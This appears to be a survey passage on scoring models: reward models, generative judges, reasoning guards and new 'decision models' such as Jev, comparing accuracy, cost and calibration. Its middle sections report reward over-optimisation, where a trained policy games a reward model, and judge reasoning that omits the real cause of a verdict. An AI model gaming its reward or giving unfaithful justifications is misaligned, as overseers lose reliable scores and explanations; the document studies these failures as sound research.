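In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained several designs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 43,201 prompts. Their generative judge writes criteria, discusses each answer and gives it a rating from 0.0 to 10.0. Their own design, LatentRM, writes the same kind of evaluation but takes the scores from a scoring head.

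The table gives Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With two answers and no ties, a τ of 0.6 means the model orders them correctly 80% of the time.

| Test set | Head only | Generative judge | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.649 | 0.586 | 0.662 |
| Maths | 0.606 | 0.541 | 0.685 |
| Science and code | 0.600 | 0.470 | 0.712 |
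| Safety | 0.929 | 0.758 | 0.850 |
| Adversarial pairs | 0.807 | 0.702 | 0.887 |
| All | 0.673 | 0.588 | 0.712 |

The head alone beats the judge on every set, even in maths. The reasoning must still be of some use, because LatentRM does better than the head alone on four of the five sets. The weak point seems to be the last step, where the judge turns its reasoning into a written number. LatentRM scores the hidden state just before each written rating, so its head uses the same text as the judge but can give a finer score.

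LatentRM's training also ties the reasoning to the score. The model writes several evaluations of the same answers, and the reward for each is

reward = log P(correct ranking | answers, evaluation)

where P comes from the head's scores. An evaluation therefore earns more if it helps the head rank the answers. A simpler version, which trained the writer and the head towards separate goals, reached 0.706 overall. Most of the gain thus comes from combining reasoning with a head, and little from the joint objective.

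Compared with the head alone, LatentRM gains 0.11 on science and code and 0.08 on maths, but only 0.01 on general chat. On safety it loses 0.08, a drop in accuracy from about 96% to 92%. Perhaps most safety cases are easy to recognise, and mistaken arguments reduce accuracy more than good ones improve it.

Before dividing the data into training and test sets, Lee and colleagues removed the 40% of examples that small networks could most easily predict from surface features of the text. This should lower the performance of a head that relies on such features, so the scoring head's lead over the judge is more convincing.

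Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Think, then Score*, found the opposite order for reward models that grade generated videos. They trained all versions from Qwen3-VL-8B, and their dataset had 22,000 pairs. On 1,469 test pairs, the scoring head alone chose the video people preferred in 58.8% of cases, the generative judge in 68.3%, and their combined model, DeScore, in 73.4%.

DeScore first writes its reasoning about a video. The software then appends a special token, and a scoring head computes the score from the hidden state at that token. In the first training stage, Wang and colleagues randomly hide the reasoning from the model so that the head also learns to use the video itself. This raised accuracy at that stage from 61.5% to 65.6%. In the second stage, reinforcement learning improves the reasoning while the Bradley–Terry loss keeps training the head.

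The order may differ partly because DeScore's reasoning was also trained on detailed labels for qualities such as camera movement. The head alone was trained only on the overall preferences, while the generative judge probably had the detailed labels too. The amount of data may also matter. VideoAlign, an existing scoring head trained on far more data, gets 72.2% on VideoGen-Bench, compared with 58.9% for Wang and colleagues' own head and 71.2% for their judge. Reasoning may therefore partly make up for a shortage of labelled pairs.

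The combined designs lose the main advantage of a scoring head because they still have to generate text. DeScore's training rewards longer reasoning up to 2,000 tokens, so one score can require around 2,000 successive passes. *Z-Reward* (2026), a method for visual generation, moves this computation into training. A reasoning model produces a distribution over scores, and a second model learns to predict that distribution directly.

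### Reasoning guards and cascades

The best-known guard that reasons is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two versions, with 20 and 120 billion weights. It takes a written policy and a text, reasons about how the rules apply, and gives a verdict. The 20-billion-weight version narrowly outperforms Shieldstral, which answers without reasoning, but this is weak evidence that reasoning helps because Shieldstral is much smaller.

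The LPG experiment with deleted rules offers a better comparison because it tested Qwen3-4B both ways, and the model adapted to the deletions more often when it could reason first. Applying an unfamiliar rule takes several steps, so reasoning should help. The case for reasoning is weaker when the policy is fixed and there are plenty of labelled examples. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

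OpenAI also described a cascade in that post. Small, fast classifiers select the content that its internal reasoning guard then examines. If a judge costs 50 times as much as a scoring head and sees only the 10% most doubtful texts, the average cost per text is

1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6

instead of 50. The cascade improves accuracy only if the head's mistakes are concentrated among those doubtful texts, as ResponseGuard's were.

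Liu and colleagues used a cascade to label Skywork's training data. If their current reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, they kept the pair. Otherwise they used language models to decide. This avoided running language models on tens of millions of pairs, but they didn't check the pairs that the reward model and the existing label both got wrong.

Any cascade that sends a judge model only the cases where the scoring head is unsure will miss the head's confident errors. For example, a head biased toward long answers will often be confidently wrong about them, so the judge never receives those cases. An operator can find such errors by also sending the judge a random sample of the cases the head scored confidently.

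### When a policy trains against the score

In the benchmarks above, nobody wrote the answers to get a high score from the model under test. Reinforcement learning does train a policy to get high scores, and the policy will find answers that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid collecting human judgements for every policy, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion weights in place of the true preferences. They had the gold model label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against a small model and checked the results with the gold model.

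They measured the distance d from the original policy as the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how much the distribution of answers has changed. The gold score rose and then fell along two simple curves:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly that improvement diminishes. When choosing the best of n answers, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers would raise the small model's score but lower the gold score. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar decline with their maths verifier.

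Larger reward models and more training data made the decline milder. A penalty for moving away from the original policy mostly acted like stopping early, and didn't give a better gold score at the same distance from that policy. The main limitation is that the gold model was itself a scoring head, so the experiment can't detect errors that both models share.

Ensembles of reward models are one remedy for overoptimization. In a similar set-up, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They scored each answer by the lowest of the models' scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n selection, but preventing it in reinforcement learning also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023)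 found in *Helping or Herding?* that comparing the models' scores can't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

More recently, *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used different rewards to train models to write code. The table gives the average share of correct programs on four benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
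| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Running the code on tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Training against the Skywork model helped, but much less than training with rewards from running the code. On a larger set of problems, the Skywork run collapsed, and its best checkpoint before the collapse reached only 30.98. The collapse is a clearer sign of over-optimisation than the lower scores, which could come from a less accurate reward alone.

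CodeScaler is also a scoring head. Its training pairs come from programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote during an earlier reinforcement learning run, so they resemble the programs the reward model later grades. Zhu and colleagues check each program's syntax first. Code with invalid syntax gets a reward of 0, and valid code with a score of z gets ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. CodeScaler can then provide rewards for training on problems without tests, but its own training required 24,000 problems with good tests.

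A better benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlate negatively with the quality of the trained policies. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results well (correlation 0.87). But in PPO training with 17 reward models, those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some higher-scoring ones did much worse because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts.

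It is unclear whether generative judges resist over-optimisation better than scoring heads. A judge that recalculates a sum should be harder to fool with a confident wrong answer, but a policy can still learn phrases that influence the judge. *RRC* (2026) turns a generative judge's rankings into rewards and reports better policies when the judge does more computation. Lee and colleagues report that LatentRM trains better policies than either the head or the judge alone. Neither result shows where true quality begins to fall under further optimisation, and few studies seem to compare the two designs directly on this point.

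### Length and style

People often prefer longer, more thorough answers, so a reward model can learn to treat length or formatting as a sign of quality. RM-Bench measures this by varying the style of a right and a wrong answer. In the easy condition the right answer has the richer style, in the normal condition the styles match, and in the hard condition the wrong answer has the richer style.

| Scoring head | Easy | Normal | Hard |
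|---|---|---|---|
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The two Llama-based Skywork models have the same base, and better training data raised accuracy in the hard condition from 49.3% to 86.5%. The smallest model was trained on the same data, but its accuracy still falls by 35 points between the easy and hard conditions, so the size of the drop also depends on the base model. Changing the loss or the architecture seems less effective. Liu and colleagues compared several variants of the older Skywork model based on Gemma 2 27B, and none had a better average than the original.

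Another option is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each token, which is easy but also penalizes answers that need to be long. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead trained two linear heads on the same hidden state, with extra loss terms that push one head's score to follow length and the other's to be independent of it. They then discarded the length head and used the other as the reward, which nearly removed the correlation with length.

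Written reasoning doesn't reliably protect against style bias. On Lee and colleagues' adversarial pairs, which come from a dataset designed to expose such biases, the generative judge scored 0.702, lower than the scoring head alone, which scored 0.807. LatentRM scored highest, at 0.887.

### Are the written reasons the real ones?

A single score is little help to a moderator who has to explain a blocked message or a developer looking for the cause of a strange score. A generative judge writes an argument that a person can check, which is probably the best reason to use one when it is no more accurate than a scoring head.

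A written judgement may leave out what decided the verdict. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models mentioned them in their reasoning. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average. A judge model could likewise prefer an answer for its length but write a justification based on accuracy.

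In combined designs, the text explains even less of the score. DeScore trains the head to work without the reasoning, so the score can depend on things that aren't in the text. Better reasoning doesn't necessarily give better scores either. When Wang and colleagues trained only the reasoning in the second stage, accuracy on VideoGen-Bench was 64.8%, compared with 76.8% when they kept training the head too.

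Researchers can learn something about why a head gave a score even though it writes no explanation. Huo and colleagues group the hidden states of labelled answers by qualities such as correctness and verbosity, then measure the distance from a new answer's hidden state to the centre of each group. They take a small distance as a sign that the score relies on that quality. Using the distances to judge how far to trust each reward raised a trained chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers, by 5.2 points.

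The distances may therefore be a useful measure of confidence, but they are weaker evidence of why an answer got its score. A linear head responds only to differences along its direction w. Two hidden states can be far apart in every other direction and still get the same score, so closeness to the "verbose" group doesn't show that verbosity affected the score. Changing only the length of an answer and scoring it again is a more direct test, and it also works for a generative judge.

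## Why do many labs already have such models, and what do decision models add?

A lab needs a reward model to grade answers when it trains a chatbot on human preferences, and a safety classifier to filter harmful text when it offers the chatbot to the public. A lab that does both already has scoring models, labelled examples and servers to run the models on. Decision models, which companies have sold since September 2026, are more general. They read a text together with a question and its possible answers, and return a probability for each answer. Reward models and most safety classifiers can't do this, but a lab that has them has most of what it needs to build a decision model.

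### What six labs have disclosed

People can't grade answers fast enough for reinforcement learning. A thousand updates with 1,024 answers each require about a million grades, while OpenAI's 2020 summarization project collected fewer than 65,000 human comparisons. Labs therefore train a reward model on such comparisons to grade the answers, and they can also use it to pick the best of several answers or to filter training data.

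Labs use guards because nobody can read every message before a chatbot replies. Guards need their own labelled data. Meta labelled nearly 14,000 pairs for the first Llama Guard.

The table lists scoring models that six large developers have described in public.

| Lab | Model | Readout | Use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reward models up to InstructGPT | New scoring head | Training | 2019–2022 |
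| OpenAI | Maths verifier and step scorer | Reserved token, label tokens | Choosing solutions | 2021, 2023 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | Written verdict after reasoning | Guard | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Constitutional Classifiers | Score at every token, later also linear probes | Guard | From 2025 |
| Google | ShieldGemma | Logits of "Yes" and "No" | Guard | 2024 |
| Meta | Two Llama 2 reward models | New scoring head | Training | 2023 |
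| Meta | Llama Guard 1 to 4 | Verdict token | Guard | 2023–2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | Written verdict (Gen), heads at every token (Stream) | Guard | 2025 |
| Alibaba | PGuard | Head on the chatbot's hidden states | Guard | 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Linear head with several outputs | Grading answers | 2024 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Reward models for current chatbots | Unknown | Training | Unknown |

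The last row matters most for the claim that labs "already have" such models. These three labs don't seem to have published how their current reward models produce a score, so we can only infer from older work that they still use scoring heads.

Programs have also taken over checking many maths and code answers, and generative judges now handle some cases where a policy needs interpreting. But a program can't check whether an explanation is clear, and a judge that reasons before every verdict is slow for live traffic.

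### What Jev does

TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first commercial decision model, in September 2026. The company's founder had worked on instruction-following at OpenAI, where reward models were central to that work. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) calls Jev a "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

A program sends Jev a text or structured record, called the state, and one or more typed questions about it. Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, gives the example of a customer who asks for a refund because a strap on an $80 backpack ripped after a week. The three types of question could be used like this:

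- A Choice picks from a list of options. What is the review mainly about: customer service, delivery, price or product quality?
- A Score places the text on an ordered scale. How positive is the review, on five levels from very negative to very positive?
- A Noul is a yes/no question. Does the reviewer ask for a refund?

Jev returns a probability for each option or level, or the probability of "yes". The developer writes the options in the request, so a new question needs no training. A Choice can have up to 255 options and a Score from two to ten levels. For these two types, Jev also returns a confidence value. If there are K options and the most likely one has probability p, TypeSafe's documentation defines it as

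confidence = (Kp − 1) / (K − 1)

This number is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when Jev gives one option a probability of 1. With four options and a top probability of 0.7, it is 0.6. A program that treats this number as the probability of being right would therefore underestimate the probability Jev gave its top option.

Almeida says that Jev is two orders of magnitude faster than existing language models. This compares Jev's response time of 70 to 500 ms with the 3 to 329 seconds that leading models take to write an answer. Any model that produces a score in one pass has much the same speed advantage. Jev can still choose the wrong option, so the claim that it "can't" hallucinate is true only in the sense that it can't return an option outside the list.

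TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a million texts of 1,000 tokens cost $42, not counting the questions. By the earlier estimate, scoring them with an eight-billion-weight model on a rented GPU would cost about $33. Jev's price is therefore roughly what one would expect for an ordinary scoring model of that size. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove that the price isn't subsidised.

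TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's size, architecture or training data. Its announcement mentions a new architecture and a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but gives no details of either. Some papers describe Jev as an encoder, but nobody outside TypeSafe can confirm this.

*Jeva* (Li and Wang, 2026) reordered the options in 600 Choice questions, and Jev's answer changed in 17% of them. Jev therefore probably reads the options as a sequence. This doesn't show whether Jev is an encoder or a decoder, because encoders can be just as sensitive to order. The encoders trained in *UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) changed their answers in 13.7% to 16.6% of cases in a similar test.

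### What a reward model or guard lacks

A reward model with a linear head has one direction w, and its training fixes what that direction measures. A user can't switch it to judging whether an answer is polite or which department should handle a complaint. ArmoRM has 19 outputs, each for a different question, but the developer chose all the questions before training.

Guards that read a policy from the prompt are closer to decision models. Shieldstral answers any yes/no question about a text, as Jev's Noul does. A developer could build a Choice from such questions by asking one about each option. For CLINC150, a test of sorting user requests by intent with 151 options, this would take 151 passes. It would also work only if "yes" scores for different options were comparable, which training on single questions doesn't guarantee.

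A decision model needs training on many kinds of questions, so that the wording of the request determines its answer. A model can be given a question and still answer without using it. DynaGuard, for example, often kept enforcing rules after researchers had deleted them from its prompt.

According to Jev's documentation, questions in the same request are isolated, so each answer depends only on the state and its own question. A guard that answers one question per pass also keeps questions isolated, but it has to process the text again for each one. If it reads several questions in one prompt, adding a question can change the answers to the others.

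The remaining gap is calibration across tasks. Reward scores aren't comparable across prompts, and a safety classifier's calibration error can vary widely between datasets. A program that uses one model for fifty different decisions needs either probabilities that mean roughly the same thing in all of them or labelled examples to set a threshold for each.

A lab's ordinary chat model comes closer to filling these gaps than its reward model does, because it already accepts any question and any list of options. To get probabilities, a developer labels the options A, B, C and so on, runs the model once, and applies a softmax to the logits of those letters. Llama Guard's score is calculated the same way, but its head has only two rows, while this method uses one row per option.

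### Reading an answer from the vocabulary

The open model this-that-model-1.0, from the company FLock.io, is a trained version of that idea. It has 1.88 billion weights. Each question ends at a fixed position, the answer slot, and each option has a label that is a single token. If h is the hidden state at the slot and w_j is the language-model head's row for the label of option j, then

P(option j) = e^(w_j·h/τ) / Σ e^(w_k·h/τ)

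where τ is a temperature and the sum runs over the options in the request. Suppose τ is 1 and three options have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whatever logits the rest of the vocabulary has. The model can't give an answer outside the list because the formula gives no probability to anything else.

One pass can fill several slots. Cheng and colleagues describe the resulting answers as conditionally independent, since the model never writes one answer into the text before computing the next. But the answers are not fully isolated, because each slot can still draw on all the questions in the request, so adding a question may change another answer.

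The model can process the questions before the state, which helps when a program applies the same questions to many texts. With 300 tokens of questions and options and 1,000 support tickets of 200 tokens each, the server can process the questions and options once and then each ticket, about 200,000 tokens in total. If the tickets came first, it would process the questions and options again for every ticket, 500,000 tokens in total. Putting a guard's policy first saves computation in the same way.

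### Does the design of the head matter?

Open decision models appeared within weeks of Jev, and one public leaderboard lists about 150. Their developers used different base models, data and heads, so published scores don't show which choice made a difference. Rastogi therefore trained five readouts on the same base model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same 15 public English datasets.

The simplest new head projects the hidden state at the end of the question and the one at the end of each option into a space of 256 dimensions. With q and o_j for the two projected vectors, and s for a learned scale,

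logit_j = s × cos(q, o_j)

A softmax over the logits then gives the probabilities. Clef, Cloudflare's open decision model, is at the other extreme, with a head that has several attention layers of its own. Nimble and Decision 3.0 use rows for answer letters, as this-that-model does, but Decision 3.0 trains its own copy of the rows. Decision 1.0 and 2.0 compare each option with the question through a small network.

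| Readout | New weights | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new datasets | Training, GPU-hours | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine head | 0.53M | 82.0% | 78.0% | 6.9 | 6.4 ms |
| Clef's head | 27.3M | 81.9% | 76.1% | 8.7 | 13.6 ms |
| Decision 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.05M | 82.0% | 76.5% | 17.4 | 9.9 ms |
| Decision 3.0, trained letter rows | 0.26M | 81.3% | 76.4% | 17.6 | 9.4 ms |
| Nimble, original letter rows | 0 | 81.6% | 79.4% | 17.8 | 9.4 ms |

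On familiar kinds of data, the readouts are almost equally accurate. The accuracy figures come from a shared format in which one prompt holds all the questions about a text. The times for the last three rows are higher partly because those designs normally use a separate prompt for each question. Rastogi tested the cosine head in both formats and found almost the same accuracy.

Nimble's lead on new datasets comes entirely from Belebele, a reading test whose options are labeled A to D. Nimble beats the cosine head by 9.8 points on Belebele but trails it by about 0.7 points on average across the other four new datasets. When Rastogi replaced the letters with symbols at test time, Nimble's accuracy on Belebele fell from 76.1% to 59.3%. The base model has presumably learned what the letters mean from seeing many multiple-choice exams. This helps with exams but is little evidence of how well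 Nimble would route a support ticket.

The choice of base model made a much larger difference than the choice of head. Replacing Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-4B raised the cosine head's accuracy from 82.0% to 85.9% on familiar datasets and from 78.0% to 88.9% on new ones. The heads were compared using a single random seed, so gaps of a point or two between them could disappear in another run, but the 11-point gain on new datasets is unlikely to.

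### Encoders and trees of questions

A decision model never generates text, so an encoder is an obvious alternative to a decoder. Mohapatra put a mask token in front of each option and scored the option by the encoder's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no" at that mask. The 380-million-weight encoder reached 69.7% to 72.1% on 13 datasets, depending on the score and loss. Qwen3-0.6B, fully trained on the same data, reached 67.6%.

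The encoder took 29 ms per decision and the decoder took 68 ms. The decoder read the input in 36 ms and used the rest of the time for a second pass to score option numbers, which can be several tokens long. A decoder with one-token labels would avoid that pass and close most of the speed gap.

An encoder's advantage seems to depend on training with bidirectional attention from the start. When Rastogi switched Qwen3-0.6B to bidirectional attention and trained it with the usual adapters, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.0 points on familiar datasets and by 5.4 to 11.8 points on new ones.

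Antunes and colleagues use an encoder for a different purpose, to guarantee that neither the order of the options nor the other questions in a request can affect an answer. Their Narrow Decision Model arranges a request as a tree, with the state at the root, the questions below it and each question's options below that question. Each token can attend only to its own part of the tree and the parts above it.

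Position numbers also follow the tree. If the state has 1,000 tokens, every question starts at position 1,000 (counting from 0), and the options of a 20-token question all start at position 1,020. Swapping two options therefore makes no difference to the network. After the encoder runs, a small network without position numbers compares each question's options with each other.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the model has to process a document without using the questions, because the state can't attend to them. Mohapatra lists processing the document and questions together as an advantage of encoders. But the tree also lets a server compute the state once and reuse it for any later question.

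Antunes and colleagues built the model for a single organisation's decisions, such as which legal unit should handle a court document. On held-out cases, a first version trained on real documents agreed 91% of the time with the language model already in use. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, since either model may be right when they disagree.

### When none of the options fits

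Softmax probabilities over the options always add up to 1, even if every option is wrong. Adding "none of these" as an option helps, but its probability depends on how many other options there are. If it has the same score as each of K other options, its probability is 1/(K + 1), which is 0.20 with four other options and 0.06 with 16.

Li and Wang separate the two questions in their model, Jeva. One part estimates the probability that any option fits, using only the highest score:

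P(some option fits) = σ((highest score − b) / τ)

where b and τ are learned. A softmax then divides that probability among the options. As long as the scores stay the same, adding more poor options doesn't make "none" less likely. Jeva also encodes every option separately from the request, so it can store an option's vector and reuse it, and the order of the options has no effect on its choice.

In Li and Wang's own tests, Jeva with a four-billion-weight base model was more accurate than Jev on every dataset they report. The other open models show how hard it is to generalise. InternDecision-2B scored 75.9% on a collection of typed questions, slightly above Jev's 74.1%. But on Banking77, where the model has to identify what a bank customer wants, it scored 48.3% with eight candidates, compared with Jev's 86.1%. It seems to have learned one style of question much better than the general task.

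### An independent test on 37 datasets

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest independent test of Jev. The researchers sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets, with one fixed question format per dataset and no examples. They sent the same requests to two open chat models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, with reasoning turned off and no extra training, and compared each model's logits for the option labels.

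| Dataset | Task | Measure | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews, good or bad | Accuracy | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| CLINC150 | User requests, 151 options | Accuracy | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.683 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | Accuracy | 0.918 | 0.817 | 0.674 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | Accuracy | 0.914 | 0.763 | 0.616 |
| LLM-AggreFact | Whether a document supports a claim | Balanced accuracy | 0.786 | 0.769 | 0.756 |
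| ToxicChat | Toxic messages to a chatbot | F1 | 0.786 | 0.779 | 0.703 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | Unfair contract terms | F1 | 0.499 | 0.582 | 0.302 |
| HelpSteer2 | Ratings of chatbot answers | Rank correlation | 0.412 | 0.443 | 0.385 |

Jev beat Gemma on all 37 datasets and Qwen on 27. But its median lead over Qwen was only one point on each dataset's own measure. A lab with a good chat model of this size can get close to Jev's scores on most of these tasks without training anything, although running a model with 27 billion weights may cost more than Jev's fee.

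Two of these datasets, ToxicChat and HelpSteer2, test tasks for which labs already use such models. On ToxicChat, Jev's F1 of 78.6 lies between Qwen3Guard's 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, so a general decision model can do about as well as a specialised guard if the two studies used comparable versions of the dataset. HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA published for training reward models, is harder. Jev's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with human ratings of helpfulness and 0.37 with ratings of correctness. Disagreement among the human raters limits how high these correlations can go, but the results give no reason to replace a reward model with Jev.

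Jev did badly in languages with little training text. On Belebele, where guessing gives 25%, its accuracy was 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. Deußer and colleagues also had it choose actions step by step in text-based games. It completed 35% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 54.5% for Qwen, and often repeated actions that had achieved nothing.

### Were the exam questions in Jev's training data?

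Some of Jev's largest leads are on old, widely copied English benchmarks, and its MMLU result looks suspicious. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet Jev answered 94.3% of MMLU's calculation-heavy questions correctly, compared with 91.3% of the rest. The two open models did clearly worse on the calculation-heavy questions than on the others (74.7% against 83.0% for Qwen). Jev also did worse on calculation in C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, scoring only 59.6% in high-school mathematics.

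Deußer and colleagues checked for memorisation in two ways. Jev's accuracy on the calculation questions stayed at 94.3% when they moved every option to a different letter, so it hadn't memorised the answer letters. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% when they removed the question and left only the options, so it hadn't learned to recognise the right answer from the options alone. Jev could still have memorised questions together with their answers. The researchers consider exposure during training the most plausible explanation and suggest changing the numbers in the questions as a decisive test. Until someone runs that test, Jev's ten-point lead over Qwen on MMLU is weak evidence of greater ability.

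### How well calibrated is Jev?

Jev's probabilities for Choice questions were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 2.8% over nearly 280,000 answers, compared with 6.3% for Qwen and 20.8% for Gemma. Large multilingual datasets account for much of Qwen's error. When Deußer and colleagues gave each of 33 datasets equal weight and included yes/no questions, the error was 7.4% for Jev and 7.5% for Qwen. Jev's special training method therefore didn't make it better calibrated than Qwen, a chat model, on the average dataset.

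Knowing which answers are uncertain is still useful. On Banking77, Jev's accuracy was 79.7% on all questions and 96.3% on the half it was most confident about. A program could act on the confident answers and send the rest to a person.

Yes/no questions need more care. On datasets with one such question per text, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.465, while the true share of "yes" answers was 0.518. On datasets with many labels per text, the average was 0.209 and the true share was 0.041. A threshold of 0.5 therefore misses harmful cases in the first setting and flags too much in the second. In a small test of 116 prompts, for example, Jev found only half of the prompt injections at that threshold, although it ranked them well above harmless prompts.

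The excess of "yes" answers comes partly from answering each question in isolation. On GoEmotions, Jev answers 28 separate questions about which emotions a comment expresses, and it can't use the fact that usually only one or two apply. Thresholds chosen on 1,000 labelled examples corrected much of the problem. They raised Jev's F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 on UNFAIR-ToS and had a similar effect for Qwen. A developer using Jev therefore doesn't need to train a classifier, but still needs to label examples to set a threshold.

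The wording of the criteria also affects Jev's answers. Antunes and colleagues cite another independent comparison in which swapping the "yes" and "no" labels between the criteria changed about half of them.

### The 68-question comparison

FLock.io's claim that this-that-model-1.0 outperforms Jev comes from its developers' own comparison. They took 68 questions about map positions from NanoJev, an open project that had already asked Jev those questions and published Jev's answers. Their model got 94.1% right, with a Brier score of 0.042, and Jev got 76.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.133.

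Cheng and colleagues point out that the gap is 12 questions. The comparison is also uneven, because their model trained on problems from NanoJev's simulator and had probably seen similar maps before. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.7%, and three large chat models answered every question correctly.

Training on similar questions made a large difference on their larger benchmark of 7,305 map questions. This-that-model scored 40.9% before the training, when chance was 34.3%, and 83.9% after training on 60,200 new questions of the same kinds. On a subset that a third party also tested Jev on, the trained model scored 84.4% and Jev scored 80.3%, though Jev presumably had no such training.

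Even then, the model had learned only to recognise mazes with short or long paths, without finding the paths or working out their length. On 300 mazes, Cheng and colleagues asked it which of five ranges the shortest path's length fell into, and then whether that length was odd or even. When it got the range right, it answered the second question correctly 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

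### From a scoring model to a decision model

Reward models and guards are not themselves decision models, and turning one into a decision model may not be the best route. Rastogi tested base models that had extra training for search, including rerankers. They were no better than ordinary versions on familiar datasets and up to 2.1 points worse on new ones. Nobody seems to have run the same test with reward models, but these results suggest that a lab should start from its best general model.

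A lab's other assets, its labels and servers, are more useful. Two of the 15 datasets in Rastogi's training mix, HelpSteer2 and OASST1, contain ratings of chatbot messages, so the lab can turn its existing labels into Score questions with little change. It can keep the same servers, and training the cosine head with Qwen3-0.6B would cost about $20 at $3 per GPU-hour.

Collecting enough different questions is harder. Cheng and colleagues found that a second round of training improved the five kinds of task it targeted but none of the other 13. Calibration was also worse on new data in Rastogi's comparison, where the heads had a calibration error of about 3% on familiar datasets and 6% to 8% on new ones, even after temperature scaling.

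A lab may also not need such generality. In the comparison that Antunes and colleagues cite, a classifier trained for the specific task was more accurate than the general decision models on almost every labelled benchmark. The older kind of scoring model is still the better default when the decision stays the same and there are plenty of labelled examples.
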